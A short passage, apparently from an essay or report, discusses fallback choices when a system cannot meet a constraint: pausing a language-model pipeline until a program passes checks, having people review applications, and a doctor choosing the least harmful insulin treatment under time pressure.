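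If doing nothing is acceptable, the system can pause. Zhang and colleagues found that after a rule change made every stored program incorrect, pausing until the language model produced one that passed prevented unauthorised actions. A company can likewise have people review applications instead of a model, although their decisions may have the same kind of bias. A patient who needs insulin at the next meal cannot wait, so the doctor has to choose the treatment that appears least harmful on the available evidence, without a guarantee that it meets the limit.
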